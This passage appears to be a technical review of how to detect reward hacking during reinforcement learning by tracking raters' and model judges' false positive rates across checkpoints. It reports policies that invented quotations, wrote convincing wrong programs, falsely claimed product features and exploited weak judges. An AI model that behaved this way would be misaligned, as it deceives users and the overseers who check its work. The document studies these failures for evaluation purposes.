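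The gap does not exceed its starting value until checkpoint 3, when correctness has already stalled. At checkpoint 4, approval is at its highest but correctness has fallen. A team choosing by approval would pick checkpoint 4, although only 52% of the answers raters accept there are right, compared with 67% at checkpoints 1 and 2. Checkpoints 2 and 3 tie for the highest correctness, and checkpoint 2 is the better choice because its FPR is lower.

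In this example, the numbers were chosen so that FPR gives the earliest signal. Model judges show a similar pattern. In most of Wang's runs, the judge had weakened before the policy's accuracy on the training problems peaked. Nobody has tested whether this happens with people. The early signal would also be hard to detect in a small study. With 100 wrong answers per checkpoint, a rise from 0.40 to 0.50 has a standard error of 7 points and could easily be chance. With 400, the standard error is 3.5 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. An evaluator also needs a rule for how large a rise counts as the onset. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* approaches this problem by planting known biases in the grader.

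### Why the rates need measuring at every checkpoint

If gold labels are scarce, an evaluator may want to work backward from approval to correctness. Solving the equation for c gives

c = (approval − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978, which adjusts for the errors of an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for model judges and estimate the two rates from a smaller set of human-labeled answers. Estimating the rates only at the first checkpoint and reusing them for the whole run saves labeling but may be unreliable.

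In the invented example, the shortcut would make growing persuasiveness look like a gain in accuracy. With the rates from checkpoint 0, the formula gives a correctness of 0.69 at checkpoint 2, 0.90 at checkpoint 3 and an impossible 1.10 at checkpoint 4. The true values are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.50.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the rates can differ greatly between real models. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its discrimination was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. For one of the two subjects in the case study, applying the same rates to both models made the more accurate model look worse, with apparent confidence. The error in the rates is divided by the discrimination, so it distorts the result most when raters can barely tell right from wrong answers. Two checkpoints of one run are more alike than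 two separate models, but a checkpoint evaluation is meant to detect changes in the rates, so assuming they are constant would defeat its purpose.

### Comparing wrong answers to the same questions

The false positive rate (FPR) measures persuasiveness more directly than approval or the gap, because its formula does not include the correctness rate. But as the policy learns to solve the easier questions, more of its remaining errors come from hard ones, so a change in FPR may partly reflect the harder questions rather than a change in persuasiveness.

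Suppose that raters always accept 30% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones. Early in training, the policy gets 50 easy and 80 hard questions wrong, and raters accept 63 of these 130 answers, or 48%. Later it gets 10 easy and 70 hard questions wrong, and raters accept 45 of these 80, or 56%. FPR has risen by eight points, although wrong answers have become no more convincing at either difficulty level.

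To avoid this, Wen and colleagues computed FPR only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. With five checkpoints, there may be few questions that the policy gets wrong at every one, so the evaluator can instead compare each checkpoint with the starting model on the questions both got wrong. Another option is to sample many answers per question. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) drew 64 answers per problem from each of 15 models and measured how often other models caught the errors, using only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once. Sampling many answers keeps more questions, but a strong model's wrong answer to an easy question may be a rare slip.

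Their results suggest that question difficulty may distort FPR less than expected. Model judges recognized right answers more often on easier problems, but their success in rejecting wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results. On hard problems their own solution was often wrong, so they rejected right answers. If people behave the same way, a policy that starts solving harder problems will mainly lower TPR, so TPR should also be computed on matched questions. But people in a hurry may not solve the problem at all, and the decline that Kirchner and colleagues found on hard problems could come from either rate.

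Matching the questions removes one explanation for a rising FPR, but the FPR may also rise because the policy becomes more competent during training. More capable models make errors that are harder to catch, even when nobody has trained them to be persuasive. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, one judge accepted 32% of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas strong models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

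Training a control policy with gold labels as the reward helps distinguish competence from learned persuasion. Wen and colleagues did this and had people judge the control's answers to 160 of their 250 questions. Correctness rose, and FPR rose much less than it had with the original reward. This supports their view that the original reward taught the policy to persuade, but a clean comparison would require the two policies to have similar accuracy.

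### Persuasive answers or lenient raters

FPR can also rise because raters have become more lenient toward all answers. TPR should then rise too, so the evaluator needs both rates. A drop in discrimination does not rule out leniency as the cause, because leniency can lower discrimination.

A simple model from signal detection theory predicts how the rates would change if raters only became more lenient. The model assumes that raters accept any answer whose perceived quality is above some threshold, and that perceived quality is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers. At checkpoint 0 of the invented example, the averages for right and wrong answers are 1.1 standard deviations apart. If raters only lowered their threshold until FPR reached 0.80, TPR would reach 0.97, and discrimination would fall from 0.40 to 0.17. At checkpoint 4, however, TPR is only 0.88. Under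 this model, right and wrong answers have become harder to tell apart, with averages only about 0.3 standard deviations apart.

Real impressions may not follow normal curves, so answers from the starting model, mixed into every session, remain a useful second check.

### How often the convincing errors occur

FPR measures how convincing a policy's wrong answers are, but not how often it gives them. The product (1 − c) × FPR, in the last column of the invented table, is the share of all answers that are wrong but approved. It falls between checkpoints 0 and 1 because fewer answers are wrong, although the wrong ones are as convincing as before.

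This distinction also matters for predicting which weakness of a judge a policy will exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied judges with more than one exploitable pattern. Choosing the pattern with the highest FPR before training predicted the outcome correctly for only two of nine starting checkpoints. A measure called exposure, which also accounts for how readily the policy produces each pattern, was correct for all nine. A judge may accept one kind of error almost every time, but the policy cannot learn to exploit an error it hardly ever makes. Evaluators with human raters should sort the accepted errors by type, since an average FPR can hide a common and convincing type among many obvious ones.

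### Both curves rise and FPR stays flat

This pattern is not a warning or a sign of damage. If TPR is also constant, approval should rise more slowly than correctness, in proportion to the raters' discrimination. If approval rises faster than that, correct answers have become easier to recognize, perhaps because the policy explains them better.

FPR can stay flat while the model's errors become more convincing if raters also get better at spotting errors with practice. Their ratings of the starting model's answers would reveal this improvement. The estimate may also be too imprecise to show a change. With 100 wrong answers at each of two checkpoints, the 95% interval for the change in FPR extends about 14 points in each direction, and a report that FPR "did not change" should include that interval.

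### Approval rises and correctness stays flat

If correctness is constant, any rise in approval comes entirely from changes in the two rates. Between checkpoints 2 and 3 of the invented run, approval rises by 8.4 points, of which wrong answers contribute 6.8 and right answers 1.7. This is a warning sign, because most of the rise comes from raters approving more wrong answers. Stopping training at this stage would preserve the policy's gains in correctness, but raters have already become less able to check its work. If the rise came only from TPR, it would be good news, because raters would be rejecting fewer right answers.

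*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with faulty automatic verifiers, uses *plateau* for the corresponding pattern, in which the true reward stalls while the proxy rises. The term does not specify a cause. Correctness may be flat because the policy has reached the limit of its ability, because the training questions are too easy or too hard, or because the policy lacks information it needs. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll offer the last explanation for the results of Wen and colleagues, whose policy saw only truncated stories.

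Such a policy may have become more persuasive, so a rising FPR can still be harmful under this explanation. But the explanation changes the remedy, which is to supply the missing information, and limits how far the result generalizes to other training runs.

### Approval rises and correctness falls

*Checking the Checkers* uses the term *divergence* for cases where an automatic proxy rises while the true reward falls. By the time this pattern is visible, the model has already got worse, and the useful response is to return to an earlier checkpoint.

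Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, produced such curves with simulated customers. They trained a shopping assistant based on Llama-2-7B, while a larger language model played the customer and rated the service immediately after the conversation. Only the assistant could see the features of the three products. The researchers scored an outcome −1 if the customer bought a product that lacked a required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. A suitable purchase scored higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product. As training progressed, satisfaction rose steadily while the outcome score fell below zero. In one case, the assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, but neither did.

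The outcome score can fall even if the assistant makes no more false statements per conversation, because persuading more customers to buy something can turn zeros into losses. The false claim about resolution shows that the assistant did misinform a customer, but separating the effect of misinformation from the effect of more purchases would require labels for the assistant's statements.

Faulty gold labels are the first rival explanation to rule out in a checkpoint evaluation. If a parser misses right answers in a new format, for example, measured correctness falls while raters continue to accept those answers, so measured FPR rises.

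A problem that disappears at a later checkpoint may still come back. *Checking the Checkers* describes a *rebound*, in which early attempts to exploit a verifier fail and become rarer, but later return and succeed. The review reports rebounds for policies that can modify their verifier. A policy cannot modify a human rater in that way, so a rebound may be less likely here, but the possibility is a reason to continue testing until the end of the run.

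### Correctness rises and raters discriminate worse

Here the policy gets better at the task while people get worse at checking its work, as in Kirchner and colleagues' run. The decline in checking matters more if anyone will rely on people to find the remaining errors.

Like a fall in raters' overall accuracy, a fall in discrimination can come from a lower TPR, which reduces approval, or a higher FPR, which raises it. Suppose correctness has risen to 0.80 and discrimination has fallen to 0.20. With a TPR of 0.65 and an FPR of 0.45, approval is 0.61, far below correctness, because raters reject many right answers. With a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.75, approval is 0.91, and raters accept three quarters of the wrong answers. Only a rise in FPR is a sign that the policy may be persuading raters to accept wrong answers. A fall in TPR suggests that right answers have become hard to read, or that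 the policy now solves problems on which raters can't recognize a right answer.

Wen and colleagues trained control policies that were rewarded only for correctness. As correctness rose, approval increased only slightly or even fell. On the story questions, training did not reward better explanations, and unconvinced raters tended to choose "unsure", which counted as not approving. A developer who judged that run by approval alone would have missed most of the improvement in correctness.

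### Training reward rises and approval does not

This pattern usually means that the policy is exploiting an error in the reward that people would not make. *Checking the Checkers* cites a case in which training against a model judge collapsed in five of ten runs on mathematics problems, and 88% of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty, which no rater would approve. Wen and colleagues point out that such exploits are less harmful than outputs that mislead people, because people can reject an output they recognize as bad.

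If reward keeps rising but approval does not, that is a good reason to inspect the reward model. This pattern alone does not signal a persuasion problem or prove that correctness has fallen. If approval falls, as it did for the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues optimized heavily, the policy has become worse in a way that people can see.

A gap between reward and approval can also have innocent causes. Approval may be close to its maximum, or the raters may be judging different prompts from those used in training. The reward model may also become less reliable as answers improve. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons in the original data, but on only 67% of comparisons between answers from later policies. Two good answers are harder to rank than a good one and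 a bad one, so a rise in reward may correspond to little real difference.

Flat approval does not rule out persuasion either. Suppose correctness falls from 0.60 to 0.50 while FPR rises from 0.40 to 0.48 and TPR stays at 0.80. Approval is 0.64 at both checkpoints, because the share of answers that are wrong but approved rises by 0.08 and the share that are right and approved falls by the same amount.

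## The study of models misleading raters, and its rerun

The before-and-after comparison by Wen and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, is the main evidence from human raters that a policy can become more convincing without becoming more correct. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll presented a re-examination of its training code at ICLR in 2026. The raters' verdicts still stand, but the likely cause of the rise in approval is now disputed.

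### Two tasks and three rewards

For the story task, Wen and colleagues reduced each *QuALITY* question to two options, the right answer and the most popular wrong one. The policy had to choose an option and argue for it. They started with Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and first trained it to imitate 531 example answers with arguments. For the programming task, they trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B to imitate 2,148 reference solutions from APPS, a collection of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, 34 on average.

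The study used three training rewards. The task-specific reward model for the story questions learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments about such stories. The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and pick the better of two models' responses.

Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they designed a rule that imitated their raters. In a pilot, the raters mostly checked programs by writing simple tests, about 2.4 per program. The rule therefore rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests, the ones that programs from the starting policy had passed most often. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation between raters (0.63). The full set of tests, which defined correctness, correlated with the verdicts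 at only 0.49.

The researchers hired 45 experienced readers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and 20 students who knew Python as raters. After each person made ten practice judgments, the researchers kept 35 readers and 10 programmers. They dropped people who were very inaccurate, agreed blindly with the policy, wrote careless tests or submitted verdicts that seemed to come from ChatGPT. This screening probably made the remaining raters harder to mislead than typical users. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the whole story. The programmers had ten minutes and could run each program on their own tests. Both groups judged the starting and trained policies' answers to 250 questions.

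### Wrong answers gained the approval

| | Stories, general reward | Stories, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Share of raters whose error rate rose | 76% | 71% | 90% |
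| p-value for the rise | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, so the first two rows of the table show which verdicts changed. The error rate counts wrong answers that raters accepted and right answers they did not accept. If correctness is constant, the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted rises by half the sum of the changes in approval and error rate. The share that are right and accepted rises by half the difference between those changes (approval minus error rate).

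With the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points, and wrong answers accounted for 8.4 of them. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points, nearly all from wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, raters accepted 10.8 points more wrong answers and 4.8 points fewer right ones. Their final error rate was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from guessing at random.

After training, the readers also accepted wrong answers with full confidence more often. The programmers mostly accepted wrong programs with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest this may be because the programmers knew the problems were hard.

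### Raters, effort and chance

A few gullible raters could have produced such averages, so Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate on the two policies. Most raters became less accurate, including nine of the ten programmers. The p-value for the programmers barely meets the usual 5% threshold, which is unsurprising with so few people.

The programmers did not make less effort with the trained policy. They spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. The readers might have made less effort, but it is impossible to tell from the time they spent, because they used the full three minutes with both policies.

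These checks suggest that the same policies would also have misled other raters. They do not show that another training run would produce a similar policy, since the study reports only one trained policy per reward. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, measured how much runs can differ. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 20 times with the same recipe on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The final policies solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles and admitted 26% to 90% of their failures. In one test, ten continuations from the same step-150 checkpoint ended with admission rates between 11% and 88%.

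Feng and colleagues did not use raters, and whether a policy admits failure is a different question from whether it persuades people. But their results show that how a policy presents its errors can vary far more between runs than its accuracy does.

The control policies trained on gold labels are better evidence about the cause, because their false positive rate rose much less. With the programming control, raters' confidence also became a better guide to whether they were right. Wen and colleagues took the controls' gain in correctness as a sign that their training code worked.

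### How the wrong answers convinced people

On the story questions, the policy invented evidence before and after training, but the evidence it invented before training was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer. When asked about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained policy wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. It supported this with quotations that gave figures in the billions for the British and American economies. A rater commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

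The starting policy also often contradicted itself. In one case it argued for the first option in detail and then defended the second, and a rater noticed the contradiction. The trained policy argued consistently for the same wrong option and convinced the rater. Some of the trained policy's arguments contained causal errors, but these were subtler than the starting policy's.

In programming, some of the trained policy's wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas the starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test. Raters could even approve the worse of two programs. In one pair, the program that the rater wrongly approved passed 26.8% of the official tests, while the one that the rater correctly rejected passed 58.3%.

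Wrong programs from the trained policy were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so raters relied on tests instead of following the logic. The programs were also less likely to contain the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

The policy's reward depended on passing easy tests, and the raters also wrote easy tests. A program adapted to one set of easy tests will often pass another, so the policy could have misled the raters without learning anything about people. This suggests that an exploit that works on the reward is most likely to work on the raters when both check answers in the same way. If so, an evaluator can anticipate some of the risk before training begins by comparing how the raters and the reward check answers.

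Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs automatically, using a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Their probe did little better than guessing on the policy they had trained, although a similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them in response to a trigger.

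### What the policy and the reward model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend the study and began by running its code for the story questions with the general reward model. They reproduced the automatic part of the result, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each trained policy had learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The published starting policy already answered B 88.5% of the time. The original researchers had not known about this.

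After seeing this pattern, they inspected the code and found that it cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, but the code kept less than an eighth of that. They then showed GPT-4o both versions of each story and asked whether the short one was enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged it insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions.

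GPT-4o answered 95% and 92% of these questions correctly when given the full stories, so it was a competent judge. However, it had to say whether the short version settled the answer *unambiguously*, so some of the versions it judged insufficient may still have contained useful hints.

The reward model received the question, the options and the policy's argument, but no part of the story, so it could not distinguish an invented quotation from a real one. Any preference it had for correct answers could come only from the wording of the options and arguments.

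A short calculation shows how little correctness could have risen. If a share s of the questions is answerable and the policy guesses between two options on the rest, its highest expected accuracy is

s + (1 − s)/2.

With s = 0.136, the validation figure, the ceiling is about 57%, and the starting policy was already at about 52%. A policy that learned everything it could from the shortened stories would have gained only about five points, and a sample of 250 questions has a standard error of about three points. Correctness was therefore almost certain to look flat, whatever the reward encouraged.

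The control trained on gold labels does not remove this problem. If it received the same shortened stories, it could still have gained a few points from the answerable questions, and perhaps more from clues in the wording of the options. An improvement in the control shows that the software can learn from a reward, but not that most questions were answerable.

The programming task had a milder form of the fault. The code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which affected roughly a third of them, and also limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll suggest that the limit on programs may have encouraged dense code, which is harder for people to read, but they would be somewhat surprised if the two limits explained most of the effect in programming.

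### The rerun with full stories

The rerun gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. This required a model that accepts longer inputs, so Llama-3.1-8B replaced Llama-2-7B. The new policy also reasoned before answering, whereas the original had to answer first and then justify its choice. Reward and accuracy now rose together, and accuracy ended at about 70%.

The size of the improvement depends on which starting value is used. The comparison before and after training shows a rise from 49% to 72%, but the curve recorded during training rises from 36% to 70% over 536 steps. Chance on a two-option question is 50%, so the curve starts well below it. Many of the policy's early responses hit the length limit before giving an answer, and these were presumably counted as wrong. If so, the comparison before and after training is the safer measure, because some of the rise in the curve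 comes from the policy learning to finish its responses.

To isolate the effect of the missing text, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the gain in correctness required the full stories. But the original divergence, with reward rising and accuracy falling, did not return.

This second result fits poorly with their own explanation that the missing text alone caused the original divergence. The divergence did not return when they restored that fault, so the change of model or the change of prompts must have been enough to prevent it. They did not test these two changes separately.

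The new instructions told the policy that a fact checker would mark each quotation as verified or unverified, and told the reward model to distrust unverified ones. Invented quotations were one of the main ways the original policy had convinced people. The warning about the fact checker may have made the new policy less likely to invent them, even if it had seen only the start of the story.

Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow, because it requires accuracy to fall. Wen and colleagues' central finding was that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same, which can happen even if a policy's accuracy is at chance throughout. The test with shortened stories does not rule this out, because no raters read the answers.

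The rerun's main limitation is that it had no raters. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll showed that a policy with enough information learned to answer correctly, but they did not measure whether its remaining wrong answers, more than a quarter of all its answers, had become more convincing. They argue that a policy has to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people, which is plausible for this kind of training. However, Kirchner and colleagues found that people became worse at checking a policy that was rewarded for correctness, so higher accuracy does not guarantee that people can still find the errors.

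They also tested only one of the three setups. The task-specific reward model was never given the stories either, so they see no reason why that setup would be unaffected. That inference is reasonable, but nobody has tested it.

### The original authors' reply

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the re-examination on the online forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original authors. They describe their policies as *model organisms*, models that researchers train under deliberately flawed conditions to study a failure. They write that the flaws in the reward were part of the design but misleading people was not, and that they never instructed the policy to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving anyone.

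They also defend the setup as realistic. Hurried people cannot check a long text for every answer, so a reward model that doesn't see the story imitates the weak supervision a policy might receive in practice. Shortened inputs are common in reinforcement-learning software, and groups with less computing power than the largest laboratories may still have to use them.

The argument about intention has some force. The raters were given the whole story and the reward model was given none of it, so the raters could have rejected the arguments that the reward model scored highly, but they accepted more of the wrong answers. The re-examination contains no data against this finding about people.

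The argument about realism is weaker. A reader with three minutes can look up at least one quotation, which the reward model could not do. The reply cites earlier studies in which judges also lacked the story. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll answer that the judges in one of these studies had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations.

The paper also presented its method as a standard training pipeline, without mentioning that the policy saw only the start of each story. A table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the code gave the policy part of it. A reader could easily assume that the table left out the story as shorthand in both cases.

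Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But they argue that the study probably overstates the effect and provides little evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary training.

Of the three setups, the objection is strongest for the story questions, where the policy could seldom determine the answer. It weakens the programming result less, because about two thirds of the problem descriptions were complete and correctness had room to rise from about 35%. But that result depends on ten raters and on a reward that used only two of each problem's tests.

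### What more checkpoints would have shown

Raters judged only the starting and final policies, so the false positive rate could have risen steadily, jumped in the first few dozen steps and stayed level, or risen above its final value and then fallen. A developer would stop training at a different point in each case.

The rerun shows that comparing only two checkpoints can mislead, even for accuracy. Accuracy dipped during the first 75 steps, while many responses were unfinished, and then rose far above its starting value. An evaluator who tested only the start and a checkpoint during the dip would have concluded that training was making the policy worse.

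The reproduced curves also hinted at the fault. Accuracy began near chance and drifted slightly down, as one would expect of a policy with nothing to learn from, whereas in typical overoptimization quality rises before it falls. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll nevertheless write that the curves looked reasonable on the surface, and the repeated letter made them suspicious. A curve is easier to interpret if the evaluator marks the chance level on it and records simple properties of the answers at each checkpoint, such as how often each option appears and how many responses are unfinished.

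### Checking that the task can be solved

Before training begins, the evaluator should measure how many questions can be answered from the exact text the policy receives, after any truncation. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll added a marker to the end of each programming problem, applied the same length limit as the training code, and counted how many markers survived. This check takes minutes, needs no model, and would also have revealed the shortened stories.

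Where text is missing, a strong model or an untimed reader can judge whether the rest is enough to answer each question. If it is enough for a share s of the questions, the ceiling on accuracy with k options is s + (1 − s)/k, which extends the two-option calculation above. If the starting policy is already near this ceiling, flat correctness is uninformative, and the evaluator should repair the task before paying any raters.

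Researchers should also check whether a careful person can tell right answers from wrong ones using only the reward model's input. If not, the reward model has little basis for scoring correct answers higher, and training will mostly select for other qualities.

Another test swaps each story for an unrelated one. If accuracy does not fall, the policy was not using the story, even if the story was complete. The policies that always gave the same letter would have failed this test.

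Unanswerable questions are still worth keeping as a separate set. People do ask models about documents that the software has silently shortened, and the best response is to say that the text does not contain the answer. Wen and colleagues' policies could not do this because they had to choose an option. An evaluator who allows that response can measure whether training makes a policy more likely to give an unsupported answer, while keeping these questions out of the main correctness curve.

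### Later studies with people

No one appears to have repeated the human part of the experiment, with either the original code or the repaired version. The closest later evidence comes from studies with different designs.

Liang and colleagues followed their simulated shopping experiments with a test on 200 people. Half of them shopped with an assistant trained on immediate satisfaction, and half with one trained on ratings given after the simulated customer had learned how the purchase turned out. The first assistant scored slightly higher immediately after the conversation, but satisfaction with it dropped sharply when people learned what the products were really like. This result supports the idea that training on immediate approval can produce approval that people later regret. But the test compares two trained policies, so it does not show how approval changed during training.

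*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared ways of explaining the same kind of answers, half of which were wrong. When people read only arguments in favor of an answer, a large share of the answers they accepted were wrong. That share was lowest when they read arguments for and against. The study involved no training, but one-sided arguments may partly explain why raters in Wen and colleagues' story experiment accepted 41% to 47% of wrong answers before reinforcement learning began. The policies in that experiment also argued only for their own answers. A policy that also had to present the case against its answer might start from a lower rate.

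## Replacing human raters with model judges

The longest published series of human ratings appears to have only three points, probably because rating takes so much time. Using a model judge saves most of that time. In each 150-step run, Wang tested the policy on 200 held-out problems at 21 points, producing 4,200 answers. At 45 seconds per answer, a person would need more than 52 hours to judge a single run. Wang's whole study, including more than 40 training runs and all the judging, took about 67 hours on A100 graphics processors. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator for research on training from human feedback, put the price of 1,000 comparisons at $300 for crowdworkers and $12 for its panel of model judges.

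With verdicts this cheap, an evaluator can afford to test a policy every few steps, but the resulting curve shows only the judge's approval.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics questions and then judge them without an answer key. Zhou paired accepted and rejected answers to the same question and used direct preference optimization to make answers like the accepted ones more likely. After two rounds, the pass rate on 1,319 test questions had reached 0.94, but accuracy was still near 0.20. The judge's discrimination had fallen from 0.31 to 0.06, so its verdicts gave almost no information about which answers were right.

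Since the model judged itself, the judge might have become more lenient during training. To check this, Zhou gave the answers to 128 of the questions to a frozen copy of the original judge. The copy accepted 65% of the wrong answers from the start of training and 89% of those from later, so the answers themselves had changed. In a control run that rewarded correct answers, the gap between pass rate and accuracy moved by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 0.03, so the cause was the judge's reward and not the training method. The wrong answers that the judge accepted later in training were shorter than the earlier ones and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

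Other judges, which had played no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, start | Wrong answers accepted, end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the best of the panel's three runs. Averaged over all three runs, the unanimous panel ended at 65%. If the three judges had erred independently, they would have agreed on only 47% of the wrong answers in the run reported here. In 117 cases, all three judges had rejected the earlier answer and accepted the later one.

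Using the whole panel as the reward made matters worse. When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three judges accepted, the panel's false positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, and the rate for the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. A policy that has to satisfy several judges may learn errors that convince judges in general.

The transfer was uneven, though. Llama's false positive rate rose by 9 points, compared with 25 for the training judge. An evaluator who monitored this run with Llama would have seen the change but underestimated its effect on the training judge.

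### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to recompute the solution helped only a little, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When Zhou required it to write down its own answer before comparing that answer with the candidate, it accepted 1.2%. The model, questions and candidate answers were the same, and the judge could still see the candidate answer.

The improvement comes from having the judge work out its own answer before considering the candidate's, so the candidate's argument can't influence it. Because the judge accepts only answers that match its own, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these questions.

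Having a judge answer the problem before grading works only if the judge can solve it. Zhou tested this on programming tasks by selecting one program that the judge accepted from 16 per task. Answering first reduced the gap between approval and correctness from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

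A more accurate judge is not always more useful for evaluating checkpoints. A human rater with 45 seconds will often read the argument without solving the problem. A model judge that reads the candidate response and gives a verdict is a more plausible stand-in for this rater than one that answers the problem first, because it can make the same kind of mistake. The judge that answers first comes closer to a gold label, and an evaluator could use it as a rough substitute where labels are missing.

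### How far the result depends on low accuracy

These results come from a model whose reasoning Zhou had suppressed to keep accuracy low. With reasoning on, it answered 76% to 88% of the questions correctly, and the gap was small. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the model answered 89% correctly and the judge's approval ended 4 points below accuracy.

This is partly because the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. In one test with reasoning on, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. High accuracy made convincing errors rarer, but such a judge would have given little protection to a user who encountered one.

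A large gap can also appear without suppressed reasoning. In the programming test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reasoned at full length and judged its own programs. When Zhou went from taking one program per task to choosing among 16 by the judge's verdict, the gap grew from 20 to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%. This selection involved no training, so the result shows that pressure toward the judge's approval can widen the gap, but not how quickly a policy would learn to widen it.

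Chance also affected the results. Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment five times with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. In three runs the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points without a gain in accuracy, and in the other two it did not rise.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Zhou measured after whole rounds of training, so the results say little about timing. Wang's curves are much denser, and they come from reinforcement learning against a separate judge that never changed. The judge received the problem and the solution, and the reward depended on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No" when Wang asked whether the final answer was correct. Wang combined policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with judges from three model families. Three of the twelve pairings, and a control run rewarded with gold labels, show the range of results:

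| Policy and source of reward | Judge's acceptance, step 0 and 150 | Accuracy, step 0 and 150 | False positive rate, start and steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, OLMo-2 1B judge | 0.62, 1.00 | 0.33, 0.02 | 0.43, 0.99 |
| 0.5B, Qwen2.5 3B judge | 0.57, 0.91 | 0.33, 0.25 | 0.27, 0.86 |
| 1.5B, Qwen2.5 7B judge | 0.66, 0.78 | 0.61, 0.61 | 0.22, 0.54 |
| 1.5B, gold labels | none | 0.61, 0.65 | none |

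The last column comes from training answers and a separately chosen cutoff, so it does not combine exactly with the other two. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance rose by 34 points while accuracy fell by 8. A developer with only the judge's acceptance curve would have seen steady progress and kept training.

Only the larger policy clearly improved when gold labels were the reward (the 95% interval for its gain was 1.3 to 9.6 points), so only its lack of progress can be attributed to the judges. Parser errors and sharpening may also have affected some of the accuracy curves, but neither could produce a change as large as the rise in false positives.

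Better judges kept more of their ability to reject wrong answers. Wang measured how much of its initial ability each judge had lost by steps 101 to 150. With the smaller policy, the Qwen judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters had lost 98%, 82% and 37%. The larger judge also lost less in the Llama and OLMo families. But size predicted the loss poorly across families, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had lost 37%, 67% and 85%.

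The judge's *AUC* at step 0, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, was a better predictor. Across the twelve pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and the ability lost was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Even the most resistant judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers, up from around a fifth at the start.

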